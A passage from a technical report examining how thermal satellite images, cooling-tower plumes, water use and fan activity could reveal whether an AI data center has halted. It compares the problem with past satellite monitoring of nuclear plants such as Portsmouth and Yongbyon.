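The standard product in that archive is also a picture without temperatures. For some scenes, ESA can supply a prototype version with brightness temperatures, which are the temperatures a perfect emitter would need to give the same readings. These can be compared numerically between dates, whereas the brightness of an ordinary picture depends on its processing. In the aircraft test images, for example, the processing brought out detail in the cold areas and turned the hottest spots plain white, so a chiller at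 full load could look identical to one at a third of that load.

### From a warm chiller to a load

Even with real temperatures, the observer has to convert them into power. For an air-cooled chiller, the link is the air that the fans pull through it:

temperature rise of the air = heat removed ÷ (airflow × heat capacity of air)

A cubic meter of air takes about 1.2 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C. If the Example site's chillers remove 120 MW and warm the air by 10 °C, the fans must move about 10,000 cubic meters per second. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the fans always run at that speed, every chiller stays in use and the chillers' surfaces warm by as much as the air. The temperatures would then follow the load:

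| State of the Example site | Site load | Chillers above surroundings | Effect on a 100 m pixel, one-tenth chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 120 MW | 10 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Ordinary inference | 80 MW | 6.7 °C | 0.67 °C |
| Half the inference stopped, freed servers off | 42 MW | 3.5 °C | 0.35 °C |
| All chips idle, models still loaded | 36 MW | 3.0 °C | 0.30 °C |
| All servers and network equipment off | 5 MW | 0.4 °C | 0.04 °C |

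HotSat-1's sensitivity was 2 °C, according to ESA, so an observer might just detect a fall from 6.7 °C during ordinary inference to 3 °C with the machines idle. A full shutdown would be clearer. But the observer could not tell a site that had stopped half its inference from one that had stopped all of it and left the machines on, because the two differ by only half a degree.

Averaging can reduce errors that vary at random from pixel to pixel. Over 80 pixels, a random error of 2 °C shrinks to about 0.2 °C. Averaging does not reduce an error that shifts the whole image, but the observer can remove much of it by comparing the chillers with something in the same scene that should not change, such as the roof of a nearby warehouse.

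Landsat needs far more patience. If weather makes the difference between the site's pixel and its neighbors vary by 1 °C from one image to the next, the error in a comparison of n images before the halt with n images after it is:

error = 1 °C × √(2 ÷ n)

The temperature falls by about 0.37 °C when machines go from ordinary inference to idle. The observer needs about 60 images from each period for that drop to be twice this error. With a usable image every 16 days, that means waiting more than two and a half years after the halt. Detecting a full shutdown would still take about 11 months. Detection would be faster at a site whose chillers fill several pixels, but still too slow to check a halt announced last week.

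Real chillers also vary their fan speed, usually slowing the fans to save power as the heat falls. If heat and airflow both fall by 70%, the air leaves as warm as before, and a single chiller can look much the same at 36 MW as at 120 MW. The operator may instead switch off some of the chillers, which then cool down while the rest stay warm. The number of warm chillers may be a better indicator of the load than the temperature of any one of them.

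To count the fans, the observer also needs an ordinary photograph sharp enough to show them. Neither thermal nor ordinary cameras help with water-cooled chillers, which are usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Do data centers heat the land around them?

All of this would matter less if a data center warmed the land for kilometers around it. Free, coarse images would then be enough to detect a halt. A paper from March 2026 suggested just such an effect, and it attracted wide press coverage. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used land surface temperatures from MODIS for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-meter grid. They started with more than 11,000 data center locations and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, where other human activity was less likely to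 affect the result. After they removed outliers and problem data, about 6,700 data points remained. For each location, they took out the seasonal pattern and compared the month in which the data center started operating with the months before:

increase = temperature in the opening month − average temperature over the previous k months

With the previous five years as the reference (k = 60), the average increase was 2.07 °C, and increases at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Reference periods from one to ten years gave similar results. The average increase was still 1 °C at a distance of 4.5 km, and the researchers detected some warming up to 10 km away.

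The Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, notes that the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat from the cooling systems. Waste heat probably can't explain the warming. By the mixing formula, even 2,000 square meters of chillers 10 °C warmer than the ground would raise the temperature of a 500-meter pixel by only 0.08 °C. There is also too little heat to warm the ground itself over such a distance. A surface 1 °C warmer radiates about 6 watts more per square meter. Over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km, or about 64 square kilometers, the extra radiation alone would come to roughly 380 MW, more than three times the Example site's total heat output.

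The pattern in the results is also odd. The average temperature jumps in the month a data center opens, though operators usually take many months to fill one with servers. No site cooled, even though ordinary weather should have made the opening month colder than average at many of the thousands of sites, whatever the data centers were doing.

In November 2026, a team led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation published a different answer in *Environmental Research Letters*. The journal's publisher describes the work in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026). Jing's team used 13 years of thermal satellite images to study 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. They compared them with control sites that had no data centers, and analyzed day and night separately.

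The daytime ground temperature at a site fell by 1.8 to 2.2 °C when a data center opened. The researchers attribute this to modern roofs reflecting more sunlight than the fields they replace. At night, when server heat should be easiest to detect, they found a negligible change directly over the buildings and less than 0.3 °C of warming across the whole cluster, which extends several kilometers. They also calculated that warming on the scale Marinoni and colleagues reported would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

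Twelve sites in one humid region are a small sample, but the team also ran tests in dry and continental climates. The ground there warmed at night, but this happened during construction, before anyone had installed the servers. Ordinary warehouses produced the same effect. The only sign of server heat was in the air, which was up to 1 °C warmer within a few hundred meters of concentrated cooling vents in dry climates, a difference that a thermal camera in orbit would hardly detect.

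Jing's team has the stronger case, because control sites and separate night readings can distinguish the effect of a building from the effect of the computers in it. Waste heat stops when the computers stop, but the effect of a pale roof remains. If the building causes nearly all the temperature change, coarse images from before and after a halt will look almost the same. Halting the entire cluster could remove at most the night warming of less than 0.3 °C, and halting one building would remove less.

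In coarse daytime images, a working data center might appear 2 °C cooler than the fields next to it, which could lead an observer to conclude wrongly that it was off.

### What sharper images have shown

The best-known thermal image of a large computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu released the image in December 2025, though its satellite had probably taken it in 2023, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025). SatVu did not identify the mine, but Rockdale is home to Riot Platforms' mine, which uses about 700 MW and is considered the largest in the United States.

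SatVu says that distinct heat signatures from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards in the image clearly show which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company also says repeated images can track changes in how a site's capacity is used. The first claim is plausible for equipment that is plainly on or off, since 3.5-meter pixels are small enough to separate one bank of cooling units from the next. But SatVu has a commercial interest in the claim, and its announcement did not include load records to check which parts were running. Differences in emissivity could also cause some of the contrast between bright and dark areas.

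Drones give a closer view. SynMax, a company that sells energy data, flew a thermal camera over a Compass data center campus in Red Oak, Texas, planned as seven units of 52 MW each. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* reports that two units were running and two others were complete but not yet operating. An industry database still listed one of the running units as under construction, with a start date of February 28, 2026, but SynMax found it operating on January 21. The company charges $1,000 for a visit, so access is a bigger obstacle than cost. A drone has to fly close to the site, and a government that wanted to hide its computing would be unlikely to allow that.

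Red Oak is a fairly good natural comparison because similar buildings stand side by side in the same weather, but SynMax gives no temperatures and no confirmation from the operator. It is also an easier case than a halt, because a unit that has never started up gives off very little heat, whereas a halted one may be full of idle machines that still give off heat. By the earlier estimates, the Example site would give off 30 to 36 MW with its machines idle. A drone flight could show that the servers had never been on or that the operator had switched everything off, but it could less easily show that working machines had gone idle.

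SatVu makes stronger claims about energy plants. Its *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 recorded activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. The announcement supports SatVu's reading of the image, but the company published both together in May, so nobody could test the reading as a prediction. SatVu also says that a night image showed the Gorgon gas plant in Australia running at 50% of capacity, but it does not explain how it got that figure or compare it with production records. The missing comparison matters because an observer would need this kind of reading to detect throttling or a partial halt.

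Neither SatVu's Rockdale announcement nor SynMax's report tests thermal images against a data center with a documented halt, and the two heat-island studies looked at data centers opening. A proper test would need images from before and after a halt, the site's own power records, and cases where machines were left idle as well as cases where they were switched off. Bitcoin mines in Texas could supply part of this test, because some cut their load when electricity is scarce and expensive. Analysts have used roof temperatures to judge whether uranium enrichment plants were running, but those plants have different machines and cooling from data centers.

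The closest case among SatVu's own images is the Al Zour oil refinery in Kuwait, which HotSat-1 photographed after a fire shut it down in 2023. According to The National, images from the next day showed less human activity at the plant, but the flare stack, which burns off unwanted gas, was still active two weeks later. An observer looking only for heat could have concluded that the refinery was still working. Chillers still removing heat from idle servers could cause the same mistake at a data center.

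## Vapor plumes and cooling fans

A thermal camera hardly detects the water vapor that carries heat away from a cooling tower, but in the right weather the vapor condenses into a white plume that an ordinary camera can photograph. The fans that move the air are also visible from above, including at air-cooled sites, which never produce a plume. Weather affects both the plume and the fans at least as much as the computers do.

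### How a cooling tower makes a plume

In an evaporative cooling tower, nozzles spray warm water over a plastic honeycomb while air flows through it. Some of the water evaporates and carries away heat, and the rest collects in a basin and returns to the building. Data centers use rows of small units called cells, each with a fan on top to move the air, unlike the large curved towers at power stations, which rely on the buoyancy of warm air.

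The air leaves the tower saturated, which means it holds as much vapor as it can at its temperature. A plume forms if mixing with the outside air produces more vapor than the mixture can hold. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 25 °C, when each kilogram of air can hold about 20 grams of vapor, and mixes with an equal amount of outside air:

| Outside air | Vapor in outside air | Vapor in the mixture | Most the mixture can hold | Result |
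|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C, 80% humidity | 4.3 g/kg | 12.2 g/kg | 10.7 g/kg at 15 °C | Visible plume |
| 35 °C, 20% humidity | 7.0 g/kg | 13.5 g/kg | 27.2 g/kg at 30 °C | No plume |

The droplets evaporate again once the plume has mixed with enough dry air. A plume's maximum size depends strongly on relative humidity, so it follows a daily cycle (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*). A plume may shrink between early morning and noon only because the air has become drier.

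### What water records could add

Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2,440 kilojoules. If a site sheds 100 MW wholly by evaporation, it needs:

100,000 kW ÷ 2,440 kJ/kg ≈ 41 kg of water per second

That is roughly 3,500 tonnes a day, which a water utility would probably notice. If the Example site had the same load but used cooling towers instead of chillers, it would evaporate about 2,800 tonnes a day during ordinary inference, 1,300 tonnes with every machine idle and models still loaded, and 180 tonnes with the machines off.

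Unlike a photograph, a water meter adds up water use over every hour of the month, including nights and cloudy days. It also reflects heat from on-site generation, which a grid meter would miss. Like a power meter, however, it cannot distinguish idle machines from a smaller number of busy ones. If half the inference stopped and the freed servers were turned off, the site would evaporate about 1,500 tonnes of water a day, only 200 more than if every server were idle.

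Water use also depends on the weather. On the cold day in the table, part of the heat leaves by warming the air, so shedding 100 MW evaporates only about 26 kg of water per second. On the hot day, the outside air is warmer than the exhaust and the tower must also cool that air, so evaporation rises to about 56 kg per second. Water use could therefore halve between July and January without any change in the computing, which makes it more reliable to compare a month with the same month a year earlier.

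The operator also buys more water than the tower evaporates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, and the operator drains some of the water to keep them from building up:

water bought = evaporation × C ÷ (C − 1)

Here C is the concentration of minerals in the tower's water divided by the concentration in the supply water. Raising C from 3 to 6 through better water treatment cuts water purchases by 20% with no change in load. Monthly bills can also make it hard to detect a halt that began mid-month, and they leave out water from the operator's own wells.

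### Why a missing plume is weak evidence

In warm, dry air, a cooling tower can run at full load without a visible plume. Some towers are designed to suppress plumes, because plumes bother neighbors and can leave ice on nearby roads. These hybrid towers warm some of the air over dry coils and mix it with the moist exhaust, so the mixture is not saturated when it leaves.

Many AI sites have no cooling towers. The Example site's air-cooled chillers give off heat without evaporating water, so they produce no plume at either 120 MW or 5 MW. Among the named sites whose cooling Epoch AI describes, the chillers at Stargate Abilene and the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater would produce no plume, but the towers at Google's Omaha site could. Epoch AI does not give the share of sites with each design, so it is uncertain how many AI data centers could show a plume. A site that its operator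 describes as having "closed-loop" cooling may still produce one, because the phrase often refers only to the sealed pipes that carry coolant past the chips, and the heat from those pipes may go to an evaporative tower outdoors.

A missing plume is stronger evidence of a shutdown if the same site usually showed one in similar weather. Suppose a tower-cooled site had a plume in 90% of earlier images taken in cold, humid weather. If the site were still working normally, the chance of five new images in similar weather all showing no plume would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If only 20% of earlier summer images showed a plume, the chance of five new summer images without one would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Both calculations assume the images are independent, which can overstate the evidence because a single dry spell or broken fan could affect all five.

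### How well software reads plumes

Software can recognize a plume fairly easily. Mommert, Sigel and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization of Industrial Smoke Plumes from Remote Sensing Data*, trained a program that found industrial smoke plumes with 94.3% accuracy in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and correctly ignored natural clouds. But they tested whether an image contained a plume, while an observer needs to know whether the plant underneath was running.

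Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual facilities, has studied that harder question at power plants, using a method developed by two of its members, WattTime and TransitionZero. In *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, Couture, Alvara and colleagues (2024) matched satellite images from 2015 to 2022 with hourly or more frequent records of electricity generation. The training data covered 74 plants with natural-draft cooling towers and 99 with wet scrubbers, which wash sulfur out of the exhaust gas and leave it moist enough to form a plume. One set of programs classified each plant as on or off, counting it as on if it was generating more than 5% of its capacity, and another estimated the fraction of capacity in use.

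The team scored the on/off judgments by mean average precision, on which a perfect program would score 1 and one that always answered "on" would score 0.5. The table gives results for Sentinel-2 and for the company Planet's small satellites:

| Type of plant | Plants held out from the training set | Plants outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-draft towers | 0.93–0.96 | 0.74–0.78 (42 plants) |
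| Wet scrubbers | 0.84–0.90 | 0.60–0.78 (3 plants) |

The scores in the last column are the better guide for an observer, who would apply the method to an unfamiliar site. At the three plants with scrubbers, all in Turkey, the programs also underestimated output by about 30–40% of capacity. The researchers suspect this is because those plants ran at about 80% of capacity on average, compared with 40–50% for the training plants. A similar bias at a data center would make a busy site look partly halted.

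For plants with natural-draft towers, the typical error in a single estimate from Sentinel-2 and Planet images was about 20% of capacity. Averaging over 30 days reduced the error to 15% for held-out plants, but it was still 20% for plants outside the training set. If the Example site had towers and the method worked equally well there, the typical error would be 24 MW, or 20% of capacity. With a month of images, the observer could probably detect the 44 MW fall from ordinary inference to idle machines with models loaded, but could not always tell a partial halt from a complete one.

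The method would probably work less well on data centers. The plants in the training data had capacities of at least 500 MW, and natural-draft towers make larger plumes than a data center's fan-driven cells. The satellites all pass in the morning, so they might miss a site that ran only at night. For scrubber plumes, the team discarded every image taken at 32 °C or above, as well as those taken in somewhat cooler but dry air. An observer applying the same rules to a desert site could go weeks in summer without a usable image.

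Couture and colleagues also found about two hundred images with visible plumes at plants that reported zero generation, and a handful with no sign of activity at plants that reported generating. They attributed most of the mismatches to time gaps or reporting errors and left those images out of the training data. That makes sense for estimating annual emissions, but an observer checking a halt needs to know how often plumes appear above plants that are supposedly off, and removing such images makes that harder to learn. Cloud filters can also discard relevant images, because they easily mistake a large plume for a cloud.

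The method can cover many sites at once. Couture and colleagues applied it to 1,042 plants in 41 countries. These are about 3% of the world's power plants but produce roughly 32% of emissions from burning fuel for electricity. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly updates with a two-month lag, which is fast for an emissions inventory but too slow to detect a recent halt.

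### From the size of a plume to megawatts

Sobecki and colleagues at the Savannah River National Laboratory tried to estimate heat output from the size of the plume. They surrounded a gas power plant's twelve-cell, fan-driven cooling tower with eight cameras and reconstructed the plume's volume 289 times. They then raised the exhaust temperature in a computer model until the simulated plume was as large as the real one, which gave an estimate of the heat released.

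The volumes ranged from about 1,300 to 2.2 million cubic meters, a far wider range than the tower's heat output could explain. The model's power estimates averaged 343 MW, compared with a measured 378 MW, but individual estimates were off by an average of 103 MW. Most of that error came from uncertainty about humidity. An error of 1 °C in the average gap between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air's moisture starts to condense, changed the average power estimate by 17%. The average estimate was 2% too low with weather data from six larger airports and 21% too low with data from five rural ones. The researchers do not know why.

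Averaging estimates from many plumes largely cancels the random errors. Averages of 50 estimates were off by only 4.5%, but collecting 50 from orbit would take more than three months with one image a day and clouds on half the days. A satellite also captures the plume from fewer angles than eight cameras on the ground. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, earlier work by the same laboratory at a nuclear plant in Georgia, concluded that measuring volume from a satellite would require a large, stable plume, two views and the plume's shadow. A data center's small plumes would rarely meet those conditions.

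### Steam at a Chinese reprocessing plant

Analysts recently used vapor to judge whether a secretive plant in Gansu province, China, had started operating. The plant is designed to separate plutonium and uranium from spent nuclear fuel, a process that needs steam for heating. The vapor came from the stacks of gas-fired boilers next to the plant.

*China's Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Facility Begins Operation* (Kobayashi, 2026) reports regular steam from January 2026 and concludes that the plant has probably started. *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (Zhang, 2026) dates the start to mid-2025 or possibly late 2024. It cites faint plumes in an image from November 11, 2024, clear plumes on January 26, 2026, and Chinese accounts of the project. Kobayashi cites Zhang's article, so the two are not fully independent, and China has not confirmed either date.

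January is the coldest month there, and Zhang warns that such plumes may be invisible in warmer weather. The boilers might therefore have started months before the air was cold enough for steam to appear regularly. They could also have been running for tests or to heat buildings. The images are good evidence that something at the site needed steam, but the conclusion that the plant was reprocessing fuel depends largely on what the analysts already knew about it. A plume above a data center likewise shows only that something inside is giving off heat.

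### Whether the fans are turning

A single satellite photograph is unlikely to show whether a fan is moving. In an image with 30-centimeter pixels, a chiller fan 0.9 meters across would be only three pixels wide, enough to count it but not to see its blades. If it turned 15 times a second, the blade tips would move about 4 cm during an exposure of a thousandth of a second, too little to cause visible blur. The 5.5-meter fans on Google's towers in Omaha would be about 18 pixels wide, so two sharp images taken moments apart might show the blades in different positions if the plume did not hide them.

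Drone video is much better suited to this. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to help determine when a data center is operating. But video can also mislead. If a four-bladed chiller fan spins at 900 rpm and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the fan makes exactly half a turn between frames and appears to stand still. Filming again at a different frame rate can show that it is turning.

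Fans may still turn at a halted site. Idle machines need cooling, and an operator may occasionally run fans on unused equipment to keep it in working order. Wind can also spin an unpowered fan.

A working site may have many motionless fans. When Sobecki and colleagues photographed the gas plant's tower, four of its twelve fans were off on one occasion and five on another. Its fans have only one speed, so the operators control the water temperature by changing how many run. Cells with their fans off still release some heat, because warm air rises through them on its own. *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection* describes a data set that could help observers recognize such cells. It contains thermal images taken from helicopters and logbook records of which of a tower's six fans were on.

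Cold weather reduces the need for fans even at full load. The heat that outdoor coils give off is roughly proportional to the airflow times the difference in temperature between the coils and the air:

heat removed ∝ airflow × (coil temperature − air temperature)

If the coils are at 40 °C, they are 10 °C warmer than the outside air on a 30 °C day and 40 °C warmer on a 0 °C day. The site therefore needs only a quarter of the airflow on the colder day to remove the same heat. The Example site's load also falls to a quarter when its machines go from full load to idle with no program loaded. If three quarters of the fans aren't turning, the machines could be idle on a 30 °C day or all busy on a freezing one.

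Motionless fans are most informative on a hot day. Chilled-water storage might let a site run without its outdoor fans for a few hours, but tens of megawatts of heat would soon use it up. If video showed every fan at an air-cooled site motionless through several hot days and nights, an observer could reasonably conclude that most of the servers were off, though a few might still be running on a small indoor cooling system.

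## Satellite checks of shut-down nuclear plants

Arms control analysts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when governments were discussing a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1998 to negotiate one, but the talks soon stalled. With a treaty in force, countries with nuclear weapons would have closed many of their production plants, and other countries would have wanted proof that the plants stayed closed. Governments might not have allowed frequent inspections of some plants because they stood next to secret defense work, so analysts asked how much they could learn from satellites.

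Gaseous-diffusion plants were the most promising targets because they used so much power. They enriched uranium by pumping it, as a gas, through porous barriers that the lighter atoms pass slightly more easily. Each pass enriches the uranium so little that reaching weapons grade takes about 4,000 stages, each with at least one compressor. More than 90% of the electricity turns into heat. The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, drew about 2,260 MW at full capacity (Zhang 2000, *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*), almost 19 times as much as the Example site. Its three process buildings covered about 38 hectares and gave off roughly 6 kW of heat per square meter.

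### Plumes, warm water and warm roofs

Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, considered vapor from cooling towers, warm water from reactors and the warm roofs of diffusion plants as signs that a plant was running. They tested the idea on declassified photographs from Corona, a US spy satellite program with film of comparable sharpness to the 1-meter commercial satellite images that were only just becoming available. A Corona photograph of the Tomsk-7 complex in Siberia from September 15, 1971 clearly shows vapor above the cooling towers of two reactors that averaged about 1,200 and 1,900 MW of heat. Zhang argues that a plume should always be visible from above at the mouth of such a tower, because the rising air is supersaturated when it leaves. A missing plume is therefore better evidence of a shutdown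 at a large natural-draft tower than at a data center's small, fan-driven cooling cells.

Warm water is easier to detect because it spreads. The four reactors at Chernobyl discharged warm water into a shared cooling pond, where it covered more than 10 square kilometers while they ran. After the 1986 accident, Landsat-5 thermal images with pixels 120 meters on a side showed that the warm water had stopped flowing.

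To be detected, a heat source smaller than a pixel has to raise the pixel's average reading by more than the sensor's threshold, which Zhang puts at 0.5 to 1 °C for Landsat-5. If today's Landsat satellites have the same threshold, they could not detect the Example site's idle machines in a single image, because the chillers would raise a pixel's reading by only about 0.3 °C. Even ordinary inference would be borderline, since it would raise the reading by about 0.67 °C.

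Two early attempts to detect heat from plants of about this size failed. Analysts compared Landsat images of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory from a day when it was running and a day when it was shut down, and found no convincing sign of heat on the day it was running. Zhang saw no evident heat from the roof of China's Lanzhou diffusion plant in a Landsat-5 image from February 3, 1989. The plant, which he estimates drew at most 86 MW, might have been off, or its heat might have been too weak for the sensor to detect.

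Despite these failures, Zhang and von Hippel concluded that commercial satellites could be important for increasing confidence in declared shutdowns. Their companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants* (2000), limits the claim to large plants without "significant concealment efforts."

### The roofs at Portsmouth

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested the roof method more closely. Portsmouth suited the test because its operators had shut down part of the plant and kept records. Building 326 had performed the last steps toward weapons-grade uranium, which Portsmouth stopped making in November 1992. By 1994, 85–90% of the stages running there in 1991 were off.

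Bernstein, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, found about 200 Landsat-5 images from 1988 to 1998. He rejected those with too much cloud, corrupted data or no preview. From the remaining 50, he chose one taken before the change and one taken after. Each process building covered only eight or nine pixels.

To find out how much of a roof's warmth came from the machines, he set the heat rising through the roof equal to the heat leaving its upper surface:

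(K ÷ Δx) × (T_inside − T_roof) = C × (T_roof − T_air) + ε × σ × (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

On the left, K is how well the roof conducts heat (0.5 watts per meter per degree) and Δx is its thickness (0.1 meters). On the right, the first term is the heat still air carries away, with C at 10 watts per square meter per degree. The second term is the heat the roof radiates, where ε is its emissivity (0.9) and σ is a physical constant. Temperatures are in kelvins.

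The air under the ceiling at Portsmouth was about 60 °C. With outside air at 4 °C, the equation gives a roof temperature of 18 °C, which is 14 °C warmer than the air. On a 35 °C day the difference shrinks to 6 °C, which Landsat could still detect. The equation leaves out sun and wind. Bernstein estimated that sunshine could add 10–15 °C and that a steady wind of 6.7 meters per second could subtract about 15 °C.

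The measured roof temperatures were these:

| Building | Change in activity, 1991 to 1994 | Above scene average, February 16, 1991 | Above scene average, March 12, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | Little change | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | Not given | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326 | About 90% of stages shut down | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

All three buildings stand out clearly on both dates, but their roofs were much warmer relative to their surroundings in 1994, when less of the plant was running. This was probably because there was a breeze when the 1991 image was taken and the air was calm for the 1994 one. An observer comparing only these two images would have concluded that activity at building 326 had increased.

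Comparing buildings within the same image removes most of this error. Building 326 was 0.6 °C cooler than building 333 in 1991 and 4.0 °C cooler in 1994, as expected after the shutdown. This 3.4 °C change is about three times its random error, but Bernstein did not consider it conclusive. The supplier had smoothed the images, which could have lowered building 326's reading by about 2 °C more than its neighbor's. A 5% change in one roof's emissivity could have shifted its reading by another 2–3 °C, and nobody had measured the emissivity. Building 330 also cooled by almost 2 °C relative to building 333, though Bernstein reports no comparable shutdown there.

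Neither image shows a process building with everything off. Bernstein expected even an empty one to be much warmer than its surroundings in daytime, because a hollow building sheds the sun's heat less efficiently than the ground does. He recommended using sharper images, taking them on calm, clear days and also at night, and occasionally measuring the roofs themselves.

He concluded that thermal images could probably show whether a large diffusion plant was operating, but could not be a robust check on their own. An operator could deliberately change the roof temperatures, and ordinary weather could also mislead an analyst. The images could still prompt an inspection, help inspectors prepare for a visit or reduce the number of visits. He is more cautious than Zhang and von Hippel mainly because he considered parts of a plant as well as the whole.

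Analysts have since used the method where they had no plant records. In *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015), Catherine Dill of the Middlebury Institute reports that the halls of China's secretive Jinkouhe plant were warmer than their surroundings in a Landsat 8 image. She takes this as support for local press accounts that the plant was still running. She gives no temperatures and no earlier image for comparison, so sunshine on the two large roofs could explain at least part of the contrast.

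### Thermal images of Yongbyon

Satellite checks have had a longer test at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. International inspectors have had no access since 2009, so outsiders use satellites to judge whether its two reactors are running. The older one, known as the 5 MWe reactor for its electrical output, produces about 25 MW of heat. The newer Experimental Light Water Reactor is designed to produce 100 MW of heat, close to the Example site's full load. Both return warmed cooling water to the Kuryong River.

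The most systematic study is *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, by Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Its analysts compared 29 Landsat images, taken between January 2022 and March 2024, with reports of operations from a United Nations panel and other sources. They never saw strong heat at the reactors during a reported shutdown, and Beyond Parallel concludes that strong heat is good evidence of operation even without other information. The evidence for this is limited because the 5 MWe reactor seldom stopped, and the study describes only three images from reported interruptions. A method that wrongly showed heat half the time would still show none in all three images one time in eight.

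Reactors often looked cool in the satellite images even while they were running. The images showed strong heat in eight months of operation and only weak heat in seven. They showed no heat on February 7, 2023, three days after another satellite had photographed cooling water flowing from the 5 MWe reactor.

The results for the complex's uranium enrichment plant were worse. The plant uses centrifuges, which need about a tenth of the energy of gaseous diffusion. The UN panel judged that it ran continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024. Beyond Parallel classifies 24 months in that period. Eleven showed strong heat, and the other 13 showed weak heat or none, which would have misled an observer who treated a cool image as proof of a shutdown.

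All seven images from December, January and February were among the weak ones, although by Bernstein's equation heat from inside a building should stand out most in cold weather. Much of the apparent heat in other months therefore probably came from sunlight on the plant's dark roofs. Night images avoid this problem. In 2021, Beyond Parallel found that the reprocessing plant, where North Korea separates plutonium from used fuel, was clearly cold on the night of September 12, but two daytime images from that autumn were inconclusive.

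A building can also stay warm after its main work has ended. Landsat images still showed strong heat at the reprocessing plant in August 2016, when ordinary photographs suggested that it had finished processing a batch of fuel. *Checks and Balances* (2016), published by the North Korea website 38 North, lists three possible reasons: the work was not over, supporting operations were continuing, or the building was still cooling down in hot weather.

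#### Sharper images in 2023

HotSat-1, SatVu's first satellite, photographed Yongbyon as the light-water reactor seemed to be starting up. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) reports little heat on October 28, 2023. Haze made the November 17 image hard to read. On November 23, warm water was flowing into the river and both reactors appeared warm. By December 6, warm water was visible at both outflows.

38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) interprets the same images more cautiously. A hot building, steam from the turbine hall and warm water in the river were strong evidence that the 5 MWe reactor was running. The light-water reactor discharged even more warm water, but its dome and turbine hall showed far less heat than expected, and the only distinct warm spot was the switchyard. The reactor might have been running at low power, or its operators might have been testing the cooling system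 with water from a temporary heater before starting the reactor.

DW reported in December 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought the warm water meant a chain reaction had begun, but could not confirm it without access. More than a year later, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) still described the reactor as apparently in start-up testing, but the IAEA later estimated that the reactor had operated about 70% of the time between August 2024 and August 2025. Analysts could see that something was heating the water, but not whether the reactor was in regular operation.

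Cooling water has been more useful for dating stops and restarts. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) reports that water was last visible leaving the light-water reactor on August 8, 2025, which fits the IAEA's judgment that the reactor had probably been shut down since early August. Water appeared again on November 13, stopped for several days and flowed consistently from November 24. An image from December 5 also showed melted snow at the outflow and a little on the turbine building's roof. In this case, analysts had a baseline, a visible outlet for most of the heat and a shutdown that lasted for months.

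#### A running reactor with a cold roof

In the summer of 2025, North Korea renovated the 5 MWe reactor building, and its heat disappeared from Landsat images. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* compares readings from before and after. On April 25, the reactor area was at 22–23 °C, above the local average of 19 °C. On November 3, the building was at 3–4 °C, below the local average, while water near the outflow was at 8 °C. Other images showed cooling water still coming from the reactor.

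The building was still cold on January 22, 2026, at −14 to −15 °C, about the same as the forest across the river, according to Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*. Bruce Songhak Chung, the analyst who wrote both articles, thinks new insulation is the most likely cause but cannot tell whether North Korea wanted to save energy or hide the heat. The new surface might also reflect more sunlight or have a lower emissivity, either of which would lower the reading. In December the building was colder than the river, which Chung finds significant, but an unheated shed could have been colder too, because liquid river water stays near 0 °C.

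Whatever its motive, an ordinary renovation can remove the heat signal from a building's roof and walls while the work inside continues. The reactor still had to release its heat, which remained detectable in the cooling water.

Visible cooling equipment can disappear as well. Burkhard and Bridges note that Yongbyon's enrichment plant lost the last of its six visible cooling units in 2021. It is unclear how the plant has kept its temperature constant since then, but the UN panel judged that it was running continuously by the following February.

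### How well the comparison fits data centers

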